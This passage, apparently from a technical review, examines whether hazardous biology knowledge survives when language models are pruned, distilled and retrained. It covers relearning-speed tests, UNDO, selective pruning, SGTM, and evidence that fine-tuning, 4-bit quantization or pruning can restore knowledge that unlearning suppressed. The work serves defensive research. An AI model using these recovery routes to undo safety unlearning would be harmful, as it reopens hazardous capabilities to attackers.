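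Finally, Lee and colleagues tested relearning by fine-tuning both students and the oracle on Korean for 500 steps, about eight million tokens. They repeated this at ten learning rates between 0.000001 and 0.001, measured the loss every five steps, and recorded the lowest loss that any rate had reached so far, which is the worst case for a defender. At every learning rate, the formerly bilingual student relearned Korean much faster than the oracle. The student with the random start learned it at about the oracle's speed.

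The same experiment on arithmetic used models of 300 million parameters, trained for 1,000 steps on roughly 100 million tokens, most of them English. The starting model learned all four operations, and its oracle learned only addition and subtraction. Relearning used multiplication and division problems mixed with English, again for 500 steps, on about two million tokens. The student that had previously learned multiplication and division recovered them quickly, while the student that started from random weights did not.

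In the language experiment, the bilingual student matched the oracle's probabilities across a billion tokens of Korean and still kept some usable knowledge of the language. Matching an oracle on a benchmark such as WMDP-Bio, which has about 1,300 questions, is much weaker evidence that a model lacks the knowledge being tested.

The experiment did more to erase inherited knowledge than ordinary filtered retraining would. The bilingual student trained on Korean text to match a teacher that did not know Korean, whereas a hazard filter removes the hazardous text and so gives the student nothing to unlearn from. The matching run was also as long as the original pretraining, while Nvidia's retraining used about 1% as many tokens as its parent models were trained on.

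Other differences suggest that a pruned model would hide less than the bilingual student did. The bilingual student wasn't pruned, so it kept all its weights, while Minitron 4B lost 73% of its parent's. Korean made up half of the pretraining text, whereas hazardous biology is a tiny share of any parent's. A language also has its own script, grammar and vocabulary, which may leave deeper traces in the weights than a body of facts. And the matching run, though long relative to pretraining, lasted only about 1,500 steps. The formula from Luo and colleagues implies that weight decay would need about 25,000 steps to erase unused features at the settings Lee and colleagues used. The experiment shows that inherited weights can hold knowledge that no test of outputs reveals, but it doesn't show how much a pruned student of several billion parameters would hide.

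### Knowledge of the subject or a general head start

Fast relearning has another possible cause. A student cut from a strong parent may pick up virology quickly because it already reads scientific prose well, with no memory of any hazardous fact. Rosati and colleagues give an extreme example with a single weight a. The input x is either +1 or −1, the correct answer is x, and the model answers ax. The developer releases it with a = 0, so it answers 0 to everything and holds no information about the correct answer. The loss is

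$$\tfrac{1}{2}(a-1)^2$$

and its slope at a = 0 is −1. One fine-tuning step of size 1 therefore moves a to 1, and the model is perfect. It relearned as fast as any model can, with nothing stored, because its input already contained what the task needed.

A study of speech recognition suggests how to separate the two causes. To imitate children who lose their first language after adoption abroad, Plantinga, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *Lost but not erased*, trained models of 109 million parameters on one language for 8,400 steps and then switched them completely to another. For models switched from German to French, accuracy on German fell to 25.9% within 4,000 steps, close to the 25.4% scored by a model given shuffled audio, which could only guess from the preceding words.

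After the French training, Plantinga and colleagues trained the models on German. Those that had learned German before French reached 70% accuracy in 14.3% fewer steps than models that had only learned French. They also beat a control group trained first on English and then on French, by 12.8%, so earlier training in a language other than German explains little of the advantage.

This design is closer to filtered retraining than the Korean experiment is, because the later training contained no German. The advantage was small. If a hazardous subject left a remnant of that size in a pruned student, an attacker would need about one-seventh fewer tokens, which would hardly change the risk. But the result comes from speech models, where most of the trace was in the lowest layers, which process sound. Facts about pathogens may not behave the same way, and the study did not involve pruning.

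For a pruned student, the counterpart of the English group is a second student, pruned in the same way from a parent trained on filtered data. It would have the general advantages of inherited weights without the hazardous knowledge. The baseline is still a model of the student's size trained from scratch on filtered data. With both controls, an evaluator can tell how much of a fast recovery comes from inherited knowledge of the hazardous subject.

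### Asking the questions

The evaluator should begin with questions, because they take little effort to run. A student that scores well above chance on the robust and cloze versions of WMDP-Bio has the knowledge, and no further tests are needed to find it. The full set is less suitable because models can guess some of its answers from the options alone. O'Brien and colleagues found that their most strictly filtered model scored 49.1% on the questions that other models could guess this way, against 34.7% on the rest.

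Both of those versions only rank candidate answers, so the evaluator should also have the student write its own answers and count any that contain the right fact as correct, even if the format is broken.

A test in only one format can make knowledge look almost completely removed when the model still has it. Chew and colleagues used RMU to remove knowledge of real people, places and other things from LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that takes both images and text. The model's score fell from 74.9% to 4.5% when it had to classify something shown in a picture, but only from 79.9% to 74.1% when it was asked in text alone.

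Putting solved examples in the prompt is another check that takes little compute. O'Brien and colleagues used 16 held-out questions with their answers, which contain none of the facts under test but show what kind of answer is expected. If the examples raise the score substantially, the model had knowledge that its earlier score did not reflect.

### Measuring relearning

If the student scores near chance on all of these, the evaluator moves on to the relearning test. Glarou and Jaggi divide the number of tokens a model needs to reach a target by the number for a filtered model of the same size, which makes results comparable between models. Let n(m, a) be the number of fine-tuning tokens that model m needs under attack setting a, where a setting is one choice of learning rate, relearning text and weights to train. The evaluator takes the fastest setting for each model and compares the two:

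$$N(m) = \min_a \, n(m,a) \qquad\qquad \rho = \frac{N(\text{student})}{N(\text{filtered control})}$$

A ρ of 0.1 means that an attacker needs a tenth as much text for the student as for the control.

Taking the minimum across learning rates matters because the best rate differs between models. Suppose that at a low rate the student needs 90 million tokens and the control 100 million, while at a higher rate they need 20 million and 80 million. An evaluator who tried only the low rate would report ρ as 0.9 instead of the correct 0.25. Chew and colleagues found an equally large effect when they varied the learning rate used for unlearning. RMU clearly beat a method called KL Min at a rate of 0.00001 but lost to it by a wide margin at 0.00005.

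O'Brien and colleagues used one learning rate, 0.00002, for all their fine-tuning attacks, and reported the average of four runs instead of the strongest. Their budget of 305 million tokens was far larger than the eight million that Lee and colleagues used, but their search was narrower. A developer can combine the larger budget with a wider search. At the 17 hours that O'Brien and colleagues needed for one run, testing ten learning rates at full length would take a week. Running all ten for the first 500 steps takes under nine hours on the same hardware, and continuing only the best three to the end adds about 48. Continuing three is safer than continuing one, because the fastest rate early on may not be the fastest later.

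The relearning text needs the same care. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) compares a text built like the removed material with one built like the test questions. The first restored the forgotten information almost completely after about 24 steps, and the second had a much weaker effect. The cautious choice is to use both, along with a harmless text such as WikiText. Researchers can apply for access to the WMDP collection of biology papers, so a developer doesn't have to gather its own.

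The evaluator then has to score the model on questions that did not appear in the relearning text. Otherwise the score may rise only because the model has memorised the answers. A target score on the cloze test is easy to interpret but noisy when the models score within a few points of chance. The loss on unseen biology papers is a finer measure, but a model can get better at predicting such text without being able to answer questions about it, so it is sensible to report both.

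If the student reaches the target in 20 million tokens and the control has not reached it after 300 million, the evaluator knows only that ρ is below 0.07. If neither reaches it, the test supports no claim beyond the token budget used. Detecting small differences also requires repeated runs. Plantinga and colleagues could detect a 14% advantage because they trained at least three models with different random starts for each condition.

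### Separating the three routes

Hazardous knowledge can reach a student through the parent's weights, the retraining text and the teacher. An evaluator who tests only the finished student can learn that it has the knowledge but not where the knowledge came from, which the developer needs to know to fix the recipe. The solution is to train several students of the same size that differ in one respect at a time.

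All the numbers below are invented to show how to read such an experiment. The target in each case is the loss on unseen biology papers of a student made with no precautions, which is pruned from the unfiltered parent and retrained on unfiltered text with that parent as teacher. A "clean" teacher was trained from a random start on filtered data. Every student has a teacher, so differences between students can't come from some having one and others not.

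| Starting weights | Retraining text | Teacher | WMDP-Bio cloze score | Tokens to reach target | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Filtered | Clean | 25% | 200M | 1.00 |
| Pruned from a filtered parent | Filtered | Clean | 25% | 160M | 0.80 |
| Pruned from the unfiltered parent | Filtered | Clean | 26% | 40M | 0.20 |
| Random | Filtered | Unfiltered parent | 26% | 120M | 0.60 |
| Pruned from the unfiltered parent | Filtered | Unfiltered parent | 27% | 20M | 0.10 |
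| Random | Unfiltered | Clean | 30% | 30M | 0.15 |

The cloze scores barely distinguish the first five students. With 1,076 questions, the sampling error near chance is about 1.3 points either way, so all five could be guessing. But the amount of training they need to relearn the hazardous knowledge differs by a factor of ten.

The baseline is the student with random weights, filtered text and a clean teacher. It is a reasonable stand-in for a model trained from scratch on filtered text, because Lee and colleagues found that a randomly initialized model trained to match a clean teacher relearned about as fast as the teacher. The student pruned from a filtered parent needs 40 million fewer tokens than this baseline. No hazardous text went into either student, so this difference comes from the general benefit of starting from trained weights, not from hazardous knowledge.

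A fair measure of what the parent's weights passed on therefore compares the two pruned students that share a clean teacher. The student from the filtered parent needs 160 million tokens to relearn the knowledge, and the student from the unfiltered parent needs 40 million, so inheriting the knowledge cuts the tokens needed by a factor of four. Comparing the student from the unfiltered parent with the one started from random weights would have given a factor of five.

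Among students started from random weights, replacing the clean teacher with the unfiltered parent reduces the tokens needed from 200 million to 120 million. These students inherited no weights and trained on filtered text, so the knowledge must have come through the teacher's probabilities. Students with both the inherited weights and the parent as teacher, which is the usual recipe with a filter added, need 20 million tokens. If the two routes worked independently, their effects would multiply, giving 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12 of the original 200 million, against the observed 0.10. In this invented case the routes don't interact much, and removing only one would leave the other's contribution in place.

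The last row checks the experiment itself. That student was trained on hazardous text, so it should relearn faster than the baseline. If it doesn't, the relearning test is too weak to detect knowledge that is certainly there, and slow relearning by any other student would not show that it lacks the knowledge.

If the student with unfiltered inherited weights and a clean teacher had needed 155 million tokens, almost as many as its counterpart from the filtered parent, pruning and retraining would have removed nearly everything useful to an attacker. The developer could then have kept the pruned start, which saves compute, and replaced only the teacher.

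Most developers don't have two large parents that differ only in their data, but O'Brien and colleagues have released such a pair, one filtered and one unfiltered, each with 6.9 billion parameters. A researcher could prune both to half their size and run every test in this table. The unfiltered parent scores only 11 points above chance on the cloze questions, so the comparison would have to rely mostly on the loss on biology papers. That parent also trained on far fewer tokens than a commercial parent, so it probably has less hazardous knowledge to pass on.

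### The objection to relearning speed

Relearning speed may depend on something other than what a model has learned. Two models with different weights can give identical outputs for every input and still respond differently to fine-tuning. Rosati and colleagues used this fact to challenge the Deep Ignorance study's main result, that models trained on filtered data resist fine-tuning on biology.

They made a rewritten version of the unfiltered model and of the most strictly filtered one. Each rewritten version behaves identically to its original, and making it requires no training or data. They then fine-tuned all four models on 1,173 WMDP-Bio questions for 293 steps and held out 100 questions for testing. The figures are averages over three runs.

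| Model | Accuracy on training questions | Accuracy on held-out questions | Steps to reach 60% in training (median) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered, original | 68.9% | 60.0% | 125 |
| Filtered, original | 58.5% | 45.3% | 150 |
| Filtered, rewritten | 69.3% | 54.0% | 125 |
| Unfiltered, rewritten | 61.5% | 42.7% | 225 |

The original filtered model learned more slowly than the unfiltered one. The rewritten filtered model caught up on the training questions, and the rewritten unfiltered model became slower than the original filtered one. Rosati and colleagues conclude that filtering may provide little or no resistance to tampering once this effect is accounted for.

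The results support a weaker conclusion. On the held-out questions, the rewritten filtered model scored six points below the unfiltered original, but with 100 questions the sampling error is about five points, so the gap might be chance. The experiments included a sped-up filtered model and a slowed-down unfiltered one, but not a sped-up unfiltered one. An attacker would use the fastest version of whichever model they had, and nobody knows whether the gap would reopen if both models were at their fastest.

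The slowed model is also an odd case. O'Brien and colleagues measured the unfiltered model at 52.8% on the full WMDP-Bio set before any fine-tuning. Rewriting the model doesn't change its answers, so if the 100 held-out questions are typical, the rewritten version finished about ten points below its starting score. Fine-tuning seems to have damaged knowledge the model already had, which is different from relearning slowly.

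The attack also differed a lot from the original one. It used plain gradient descent at a single learning rate for 293 steps on exam questions, whereas O'Brien and colleagues had fine-tuned for about 10,000 steps on scientific papers. Rosati and colleagues limit their conclusion to these runs and this budget.

A wider search of learning rates may not answer the objection, even though it would find a fast setting for each model however its weights were written. In a smaller experiment, Rosati and colleagues removed two news topics from BERT-Tiny, a very small language model, then fine-tuned to restore them at three learning rates and counted only the fastest. The original version took 280 steps and the version with rewritten weights took 25. This was a single run, and both versions were fastest at the highest rate tried, so a still higher one might have narrowed the gap. A control that had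 never trained on the news topics learned them in about 75 steps, while the treated model took about 252 on average over three runs. A treated model can thus be slower to relearn a topic than an ignorant model is to learn it, which weakens slow relearning as a sign of ignorance. However, the control was much worse at the topics the treated model had kept, so the two weren't well matched.

The theoretical part of the objection is harder to dispute. Suppose a developer guarantees that recovery takes at least B steps, and bases this only on how much information the weights contain. Rewriting leaves the information unchanged, so the same guarantee has to cover every equivalent version g(θ) of the weights θ:

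$$B \le \min_g \, \tau(g(\theta))$$

Here τ is the number of steps an attacker needs. A guarantee has to hold for the version that recovers fastest, and the one-weight example recovers in a single step, so the minimum can be as low as one. Rosati and colleagues say this limits what can be certified by removing information, but that filtering and unlearning may still slow an attacker down. Their paper appeared in October 2026, so the Deep Ignorance researchers have had little time to respond.

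### What relearning can still establish

Fast relearning is still solid evidence of risk. If a student recovers the subject after 20 million tokens, an attacker can do the same, however the weights are written. Slow relearning is weaker evidence of safety, because it only covers the attacks somebody tried. A developer who reports it should state the optimiser, the learning rates, which weights were free to change and how much tuning went into the attack. Rosati and colleagues ask for much the same. The evaluator should include equivalent rewritings of the weights among the attack settings when finding the minimum number of tokens needed to relearn, and should run the same search on the control as on the student.

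The objection also applies to the comparison table. A student that starts from pruned weights and one that starts from random weights may differ in how their weights are arranged as well as in what they know, and the arrangement could affect ρ. This is less of a problem between the two pruned students, because the same method pruned both from parents with the same architecture and training settings. That is another reason to measure inherited knowledge by comparing those two, although ruling out the effect would still require a search over rewritings.

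One version of the relearning test avoids the dispute about speed. The evaluator fine-tunes the student on text that can't teach it the answers, then asks the questions. The text might be ordinary Wikipedia articles, or papers on one group of hazardous topics when the questions cover another group that can't be inferred from the first. O'Brien and colleagues came close to this when they fine-tuned their circuit-broken model on WikiText. Almost all of what a model regains this way must already have been in its weights. If the student's score rises well above that of a filtered control fine-tuned on the same text, the student inherited the knowledge. If the score doesn't rise, the student may still have the knowledge, and a more direct attack might recover it.

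## Removing the knowledge before or during compression

A relearning test may show that a student has inherited hazardous knowledge when the developer has only an unfiltered parent. The developer can then suppress the knowledge in the parent and make a new student, damage the inherited weights and repair them with a cleaner teacher, or find and delete the parts of the network that hold the knowledge. Researchers have tried all three methods, mostly on small models and harmless stand-in subjects, and almost never on a pruned and retrained student.

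### Suppressing the knowledge in the parent

Unlearning starts with a forget set of text on the subject to remove and a retain set that represents everything the model should keep. Lee and colleagues tested three common methods that all train on both sets at once. GradDiff raises the next-token loss on the forget set and lowers it on the retain set. MaxEnt pushes the model's predictions on the forget set towards equal probability for every token in the vocabulary. RMU pushes the network's internal activations on forget text towards a random direction and keeps its activations on retain text close to their original values.

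These methods are quick. On the English-and-Korean model from the same group's oracle experiment, MaxEnt took 100 steps to raise the loss on Korean from 3.47 to 12.4, while the loss on English rose only from 4.94 to 4.99. A model that gave equal probability to each of the roughly 256,000 tokens in the vocabulary would have a loss of about 12.5, so the treated model was almost purely guessing on Korean. GradDiff pushed the Korean loss as high as 35, far higher than ignorance alone would produce. RMU did more damage to English here, raising its loss to 5.46 even at the lowest learning rate.

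The suppression is shallow. When Lee's group fine-tuned the treated models on Korean, the models quickly regained the language. Open-weight developers should expect hazardous knowledge to return in the same way, since *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* concludes from earlier work that a capability is extremely hard to remove once a base model has it.

### Distilling the suppressed parent into a random start

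The suppressed model is still useful as a teacher. Lee and colleagues took a model of the same shape with random weights and trained it to match the suppressed model's output probabilities, using forward KL divergence. They trained it on the original pretraining mix, including the Korean text, without labels to distinguish the Korean documents from the rest, and for as many steps as the original pretraining.

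The resulting students relearned Korean, or multiplication and division in the arithmetic version, much more slowly than the suppressed models they had learned from. In some cases their relearning curves came close to those of a filtered-from-scratch model. The results were uneven, although the paper's introduction calls the rates comparable in general. On arithmetic, the student made after RMU did less well than the others but still improved markedly on its teacher. That teacher had kept 62% accuracy on addition and subtraction and 6.8% on the operations it was supposed to lose, against 80% and 1.3% for the MaxEnt teacher. Because a student learns from its teacher's output probabilities, any unwanted ability they still reflect can pass to the student.

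The method works because the student learns only from the teacher's outputs. Latent knowledge that never affects those outputs cannot reach the student, whereas a student that starts from the parent's weights inherits it directly. But if a developer adds ordinary next-token loss on unfiltered text, as many distillation recipes do, the student will learn the hazardous subject from the text itself. Nvidia's Minitron recipe happens to avoid this because it trained only on the teacher's probabilities.

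Hazardous biology may be harder to remove, because it overlaps with permitted biology far more than Korean does with English. A suppressed teacher could still pass on some hazardous knowledge through harmless text, and the Korean and arithmetic experiments couldn't have detected that.

None of these students was pruned or smaller than its teacher. A smaller student should still work, because matching output probabilities doesn't require the two networks to have the same shape. But the student doesn't reuse the parent's weights, so the developer loses the saving that makes pruning attractive.

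### Partly resetting the weights

Lee and colleagues also tried a middle course, in which the student keeps a weakened copy of the suppressed model's weights. They call it UNDO, for Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs. The developer first unlearns the subject, then damages every weight, then distils the damaged network back towards the suppressed model. The damage follows one formula:

$$\theta_{\text{damaged}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{suppressed}} + \alpha\beta N$$

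Here N is random noise of the kind used to initialise a new network, α is the fraction of the old weight to replace, and β sets the size of the noise. With α at 0 the weight doesn't change, and with α and β both at 1 the result is a random start. If the weight is 0.050, the noise value is 0.040, α is 0.6 and β is 0.1, the damaged weight is 0.4 × 0.050 + 0.06 × 0.040, or about 0.022. Most of the change comes from shrinking the weight.

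The researchers tried eleven values of α between 0.1 and 0.8, with β fixed at 0.1. For each one they distilled until the student reached 95% of the teacher's performance on the retained subject, or until it had gone once through the pretraining data. They measured robustness on a scale where P is performance on the forgotten subject after relearning:

$$\frac{P_{\text{UNDO}} - P_{\text{unlearned}}}{P_{\text{filtered}} - P_{\text{unlearned}}}$$

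A value of 0 means the student resists relearning no better than the suppressed model, and 1 means it matches a filtered-from-scratch model.

More damage to the weights made the model more robust but took more compute to repair. On Korean the relationship was roughly linear, and even an α of 0.2 helped noticeably. Arithmetic needed an α of at least 0.55 for a meaningful gain. The noise scale β mattered much less than α, and shrinking the weights without adding noise could also work.

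The paper's main claim is that UNDO, at its strongest setting, matches the robustness of retraining on perfectly filtered data while using 60% to 80% of the compute and labels on only 0.01% of the pretraining data. Only the unlearning step needs labels, because the distillation runs on unlabelled text. Both figures come from the Korean and arithmetic models, which have 100 and 300 million parameters. The models were also weak, as an English loss of 4.94 corresponds to a perplexity of about 140. The saving in labels may matter less than it appears to, since the most demanding filter that O'Brien and colleagues built for Deep Ignorance added less than 1% to the training compute.

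### The test on WMDP

The most realistic test used Gemma-2-2B, an open model from Google with about two billion parameters. Lee and colleagues suppressed its WMDP biology or cyber knowledge with MaxEnt or RMU, then applied UNDO with α at 0.25 and β at 0. They attacked the resulting models with fine-tuning setups that varied the text, its format and the learning rate, and judged each method by the most successful attack against it. Models treated with UNDO relearned more slowly than models treated with unlearning alone, for both subjects and both unlearning methods.

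UNDO lowered MMLU scores by an average of 4.88%. Its trade-off between general ability and resistance to relearning was similar to that of the other methods tested, whereas it had a clear lead on the toy tasks.

Lee's group blames undertraining, and their figures support this. They distilled on 300 million tokens, 0.015% of the two trillion Google used to train the model. Distilling on that many tokens could not repair stronger damage, as the scores below show.

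| α (β = 0) | MMLU after distillation | Chance-corrected retention |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (original model) | 55% | 100% |
| 0.25 | 49% | 80% |
| 0.35 | 37% | 40% |
| 0.6 | 25% | 0% |

In the toy experiments, repairing an α of 0.6 took about 35% of the pretraining corpus for the language model and 20% for the arithmetic model. If the same shares held for Gemma-2-2B, the repair would take 400 to 700 billion tokens, four to seven times as many as Nvidia used to retrain Minitron 8B but far fewer than Meta used for its small Llama models.

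Setting β to 0 also means that shrinking the weights destroys no information. Every weight shrinks by the same factor, so anyone could divide the weights by 0.75 to recover the suppressed model. Any removal in the WMDP test must therefore have happened during the distillation that followed. Shrinking probably helps by making each later update larger relative to the weight it changes, but a short distillation run gives that process little time to work.

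### How this damage differs from pruning

Pruning and UNDO both damage a network and then repair it, but they damage it differently, so pruning may not remove knowledge as UNDO does. Pruning multiplies each weight by either 1 or 0, depending on its importance score, while UNDO multiplies every weight by the same number between 0 and 1. Pruning 50% of the weights therefore leaves the other half exactly as they were in the parent, whereas UNDO at an α of 0.5 halves every weight.

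The importance score helps a developer build a good small model, but it is a drawback when the goal is to remove knowledge. If hazardous biology shares its most active channels with ordinary medicine, pruning by this score will keep those channels, along with whatever they hold about pathogens.

The amount of training needed for repair also suggests that pruning leaves much of the old network in place. Nvidia repaired Minitron 8B, which had lost 46% of its parent's parameters, with 1.2% of the parent's tokens, while the toy UNDO models needed 20% to 35% of their parents' tokens at an α of 0.6. The comparison is loose, because the models differ in size by a factor of about thirty or eighty and the two recipes stopped at different points, but it gives no reason to treat pruning as a substitute for resetting the weights.

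A developer could combine the two by pruning the parent, shrinking the surviving weights, and distilling from a suppressed copy of the parent. This would take more compute than Nvidia's recipe and less than starting from random weights. Nobody has published a test of this combination.

### Choosing what to delete

The importance score need not ignore the subject. Pochinkov and Schoots (2024), in *Dissecting Language Models*, score each neuron on two datasets instead of one. In its simplest version, a neuron's importance to a dataset D is the average size of its activation z over that dataset, and its score is a ratio:

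$$I(D,n) = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{d \in D} |z(d)| \qquad\qquad \text{Score}(n) = \frac{I(D_{\text{forget}},n)}{I(D_{\text{retain}},n)+\epsilon}$$

The small constant ε prevents division by zero. The method deletes the highest-scoring neurons, then recomputes the scores on the pruned model and deletes more, because other neurons sometimes take over the functions of the deleted ones.

In a hypothetical pair of neurons, the first has an average activation of 0.8 on general text and 2.4 on virology, giving it a score of 3. The second has 0.3 on general text and 0.1 on virology, giving it a score of about 0.33. Ordinary pruning would delete the second neuron because it is less active on general text, whereas selective pruning would delete the first because it has the higher score.

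Pochinkov and Schoots tried to make models forget computer code. In OPT-6.7B, an older open model from Meta, they could cut next-token accuracy on code by about 80%, but accuracy on general text fell by 20%. A gentler setting cut accuracy by 35% on code and 5% on general text. Those losses on general text are large, even though code is an easy target because it looks so unlike prose. Separating Python from other programming languages worked less well. Virology is closer to the rest of biology than code is to prose, so removing it would probably cause larger losses elsewhere.

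Abilities were also easier to separate in parent models trained with dropout, a technique that switches off random neurons during training, than in Pythia, which was trained without it. On Llama 2 7B, deleting 0.5% of the feed-forward neurons and 0.5% of the attention neurons cut the share of toxic comments from 1.5% to zero, while MMLU fell only from 33.6% to 33.0%. That test removed a tendency to write insults, though, rather than factual knowledge.

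Pochinkov and Schoots worked with pruned models, which makes their study more relevant than most. But they never retrained the models, and they did not measure how much fine-tuning would restore the removed ability, citing the cost. It is therefore unclear whether selective pruning erases knowledge or only disconnects it.

Tai, Zheng and Yeh (2026), in *PruneForget*, use the content they want a model to forget to guide its compression, so that a single operation shrinks the model and removes that content. They report that this works on image classifiers and image generators, but they did not test language models.

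Ordinary pruning can reduce a model's word-for-word recall of its training data, even when nothing guides it to remove particular knowledge. In *Pruning as a Defense*, Gupta, Waghela and colleagues (2025) gave Pythia models the opening of a passage from their training data and checked whether they could continue it word for word. For the 12-billion-parameter model, removing the smallest 35% to 45% of its weights lowered the share of passages it could complete from 2.2% to 1.4% and raised perplexity from 7.4 to 8.2. But a model loses the ability to recite a passage much more easily than it loses knowledge of what the passage says. Gupta and colleagues also did not retrain the pruned models or test for relearning, so their result is not evidence that pruning removes hazardous knowledge.

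All of this assumes that knowledge is stored in particular parts of a model. Sadhu, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) tested this in *Forgetting That Sticks*, using WMDP-Bio and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They traced which feed-forward layers contributed most to correct answers and restricted unlearning to ten of them. The WMDP-Bio score fell from 76.3% to 43.0%, while MMLU fell from 60.3% to 57.3%. When they applied the same procedure to ten randomly chosen layers, WMDP-Bio fell only to 50.0% and MMLU dropped to 47.0%. Choosing the right layers therefore matters mostly because it preserves the model's other abilities. It is still unclear whether a model scoring 43% lacks the knowledge, because always picking the longest option scores 46% on this test.

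### Building a removable part into the parent

A developer who trains the parent can decide in advance which parts of the network will hold the hazardous knowledge. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) do this with Selective GradienT Masking (SGTM), described in *Beyond Data Filtering*, a project from Anthropic and its fellows programme. They trained a model of 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia and chose biology, 3.7% of the tokens, as the subject to remove. In every block, they reserved one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 feed-forward units for biology.

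Training then handles text in three ways. When a document is labeled as biology, the whole network makes the prediction, but only the reserved weights are updated. When a document is confidently classified as another subject, the reserved weights are set to zero during the prediction, so the rest of the network learns to predict without them. The remaining 90% of non-biology text goes through ordinary training. After training, the developer permanently sets the reserved weights to zero.

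SGTM differs most from filtering in how it handles the ordinary stream, which includes any biology text that the labels missed. With filtering, the whole model would learn from that text. Under SGTM, the model already relies mostly on the reserved weights for biology, so the missed text mainly updates those weights. In a smaller experiment with Spanish as the subject to remove, 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens left about as much knowledge of Spanish in the model as 965,000 would have left in an ordinary run, a leak of 0.7%. The leak shrank as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters.

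Shilov and colleagues then fine-tuned the finished models on an even mix of biology and other text, and counted the steps until each model's loss on biology matched that of a model trained on everything. The last column gives each step count divided by the strict filter's, as in the ratio ρ.

| Model | Steps | Biology tokens | Relative to strict filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU after ordinary training | 50 | 13M | 0.14 |
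| Weak filter (removes biology) | 325 | 85M | 0.93 |
| Strict filter (also medicine, chemistry and environment) | 350 | 92M | 1.00 |
| SGTM | 350 | 92M | 1.00 |

The table is some of the plainest evidence against relying on unlearning alone. After RMU, a model needed only one-seventh as much text to relearn the removed knowledge as the strictly filtered model did. SGTM matched the strict filter while keeping more knowledge of medicine and chemistry. It also slowed general learning by about 5% or 6%, which may explain part of its resistance to relearning. When Shilov's group compared it with filtered models stopped early at the same general loss, its relearning curve merged with the weak filter's towards the end.

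The model is about thirty times smaller than Llama 3.1 8B, and the researchers say it is too small for WMDP to give a meaningful result. A more basic problem for someone who has to start from an existing unfiltered parent is that SGTM influences where a model stores knowledge during pretraining, and the parent's knowledge is already spread throughout the model. Shilov and colleagues mention a variant by Schoepf and colleagues that works after training and moves unwanted knowledge into newly added neurons, which would suit this case better.

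*Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) applies the idea to mixture-of-experts models, in which a router sends each token to a few of many sub-networks, called experts. The developer steers hazardous material into chosen experts and removes them before release. According to the paper, the hazardous knowledge doesn't reappear in the rest of the network during later fine-tuning, because the router keeps sending the relevant tokens to the same experts. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) applies gradient routing, the family of methods that includes SGTM, to models of 8 billion parameters in reinforcement learning and 32 billion in fine-tuning, but it targets unwanted behaviours rather than knowledge. Neither paper's method has been tested in the case that matters here, in which a developer cuts out the reserved part, prunes the remainder to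 a fraction of its size and retrains it.

### Compression can bring suppressed knowledge back

Most people who download a small model run it in a compressed form. Quantization compresses a model by storing each weight with fewer bits, and at 4 bits a weight can take only 16 values. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024) reports that quantization can undo unlearning. Models treated with unlearning methods designed to protect general ability retained an average of 21% of the knowledge they were meant to lose before quantization, and 83% after 4-bit quantization.

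Rounding a model's weights to 4 bits can undo unlearning because unlearning spreads tiny changes over billions of weights. Sadhu and colleagues found that the smallest gap between two neighbouring 4-bit values in Llama 3.1 8B's feed-forward layers is about 0.00084, and that the changes from unlearning were 47 to 828 times smaller. Almost every changed weight therefore rounds to the same value it would have had without unlearning. Abitante, Pasquali and colleagues (2026) independently reached the same diagnosis in *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation*, and propose concentrating the unlearning in a small add-on so that the changes are large enough to survive rounding.

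The effect looks much smaller on hazardous knowledge in the results that Sadhu's group reports for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. NPO and SimNPO treat the forget set as examples of bad answers. MANSU, the group's own method, enlarges each change until it exceeds the rounding gap.

| Method | WMDP-Bio | WMDP-Bio after 4-bit | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.3% | – | 60.3% |
| Gradient ascent, all weights | 26.0% | 31.0% | 23.5% |
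| Gradient ascent, three layers | 54.7% | 57.3% | 48.3% |
| NPO | 44.3% | 42.3% | 56.3% |
| SimNPO | 25.0% | 25.0% | 29.5% |
| MANSU | 43.0% | 39.0% | 57.3% |

The largest recovery is five points, in a model whose MMLU score had already fallen to chance. The paper's text reports six to seven points, but its table doesn't support that. The methods that brought WMDP-Bio down to chance wrecked the model, while those that preserved MMLU left WMDP-Bio scores in the forties. None of these models were tested for relearning, so even MANSU's result shows only that rounding doesn't reverse the removal.

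Other reports are mixed. *KUDA* (2026) finds that its method's WMDP result holds at 8 and 4 bits. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) tested its method on a benchmark of news articles and books. After 4-bit quantization, the score on questions about the forgotten news rose by 9.4 points to 28.8, while the score for books fell by 5.4 points. The size of the rebound seems to depend on the unlearning method and the material, so a developer can't assume that a figure from another model applies to their own.

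Pruning can have the same effect. In an informal 2026 experiment that has not been peer-reviewed, a researcher taught an eight-billion-parameter model facts about invented authors, removed them with three unlearning methods, and then deleted the smallest 10%, 20% or 30% of the weights. For all three methods, the facts came back slightly at 10% and almost completely at 30%. General ability held up, and even improved for one method, so a developer who tracked only general scores would have thought the pruning had succeeded. The proposed explanation is that unlearning made its largest changes disproportionately to small weights, which this kind of pruning removes first.

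The experiment tested one model and one set of planted facts, which are easier both to remove and to restore than knowledge from pretraining. It deleted individual weights by size alone and did not retrain the model afterwards, whereas Nvidia, Meta and Mistral removed whole layers or channels, so its pruned model differs from the pruned students that developers release. The main reason to take the experiment seriously is that its results point to the same mechanism as the quantization results.

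### Why the order of the steps matters

If a developer unlearns hazardous knowledge in an unfiltered parent, then prunes and retrains as usual, each later step works against the unlearning. Pruning may delete the small changes that suppressed the knowledge. Retraining then runs a hundred billion tokens of harmless text through the model, which can be enough to undo the suppression. In the Deep Ignorance study, fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia articles brought back knowledge that circuit breaking had suppressed. If the developer uses the original parent as the teacher, the student also learns from a model whose hazardous knowledge was never suppressed.

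The last of these problems is easy to fix, because the suppressed copy of the parent can serve as the teacher with no extra work, but this doesn't fix the others. A pruned student still carries the parent's weights, and the oracle-matching experiment showed that a student with inherited weights can match a clean teacher almost perfectly and still relearn hazardous knowledge quickly. Filtering the retraining text also removes the passages on which the suppressed teacher's uninformative predictions could train the student not to produce that knowledge. Keeping those passages would allow this training only if the teacher's probabilities are the sole target, and even then it would suppress the knowledge without removing it.

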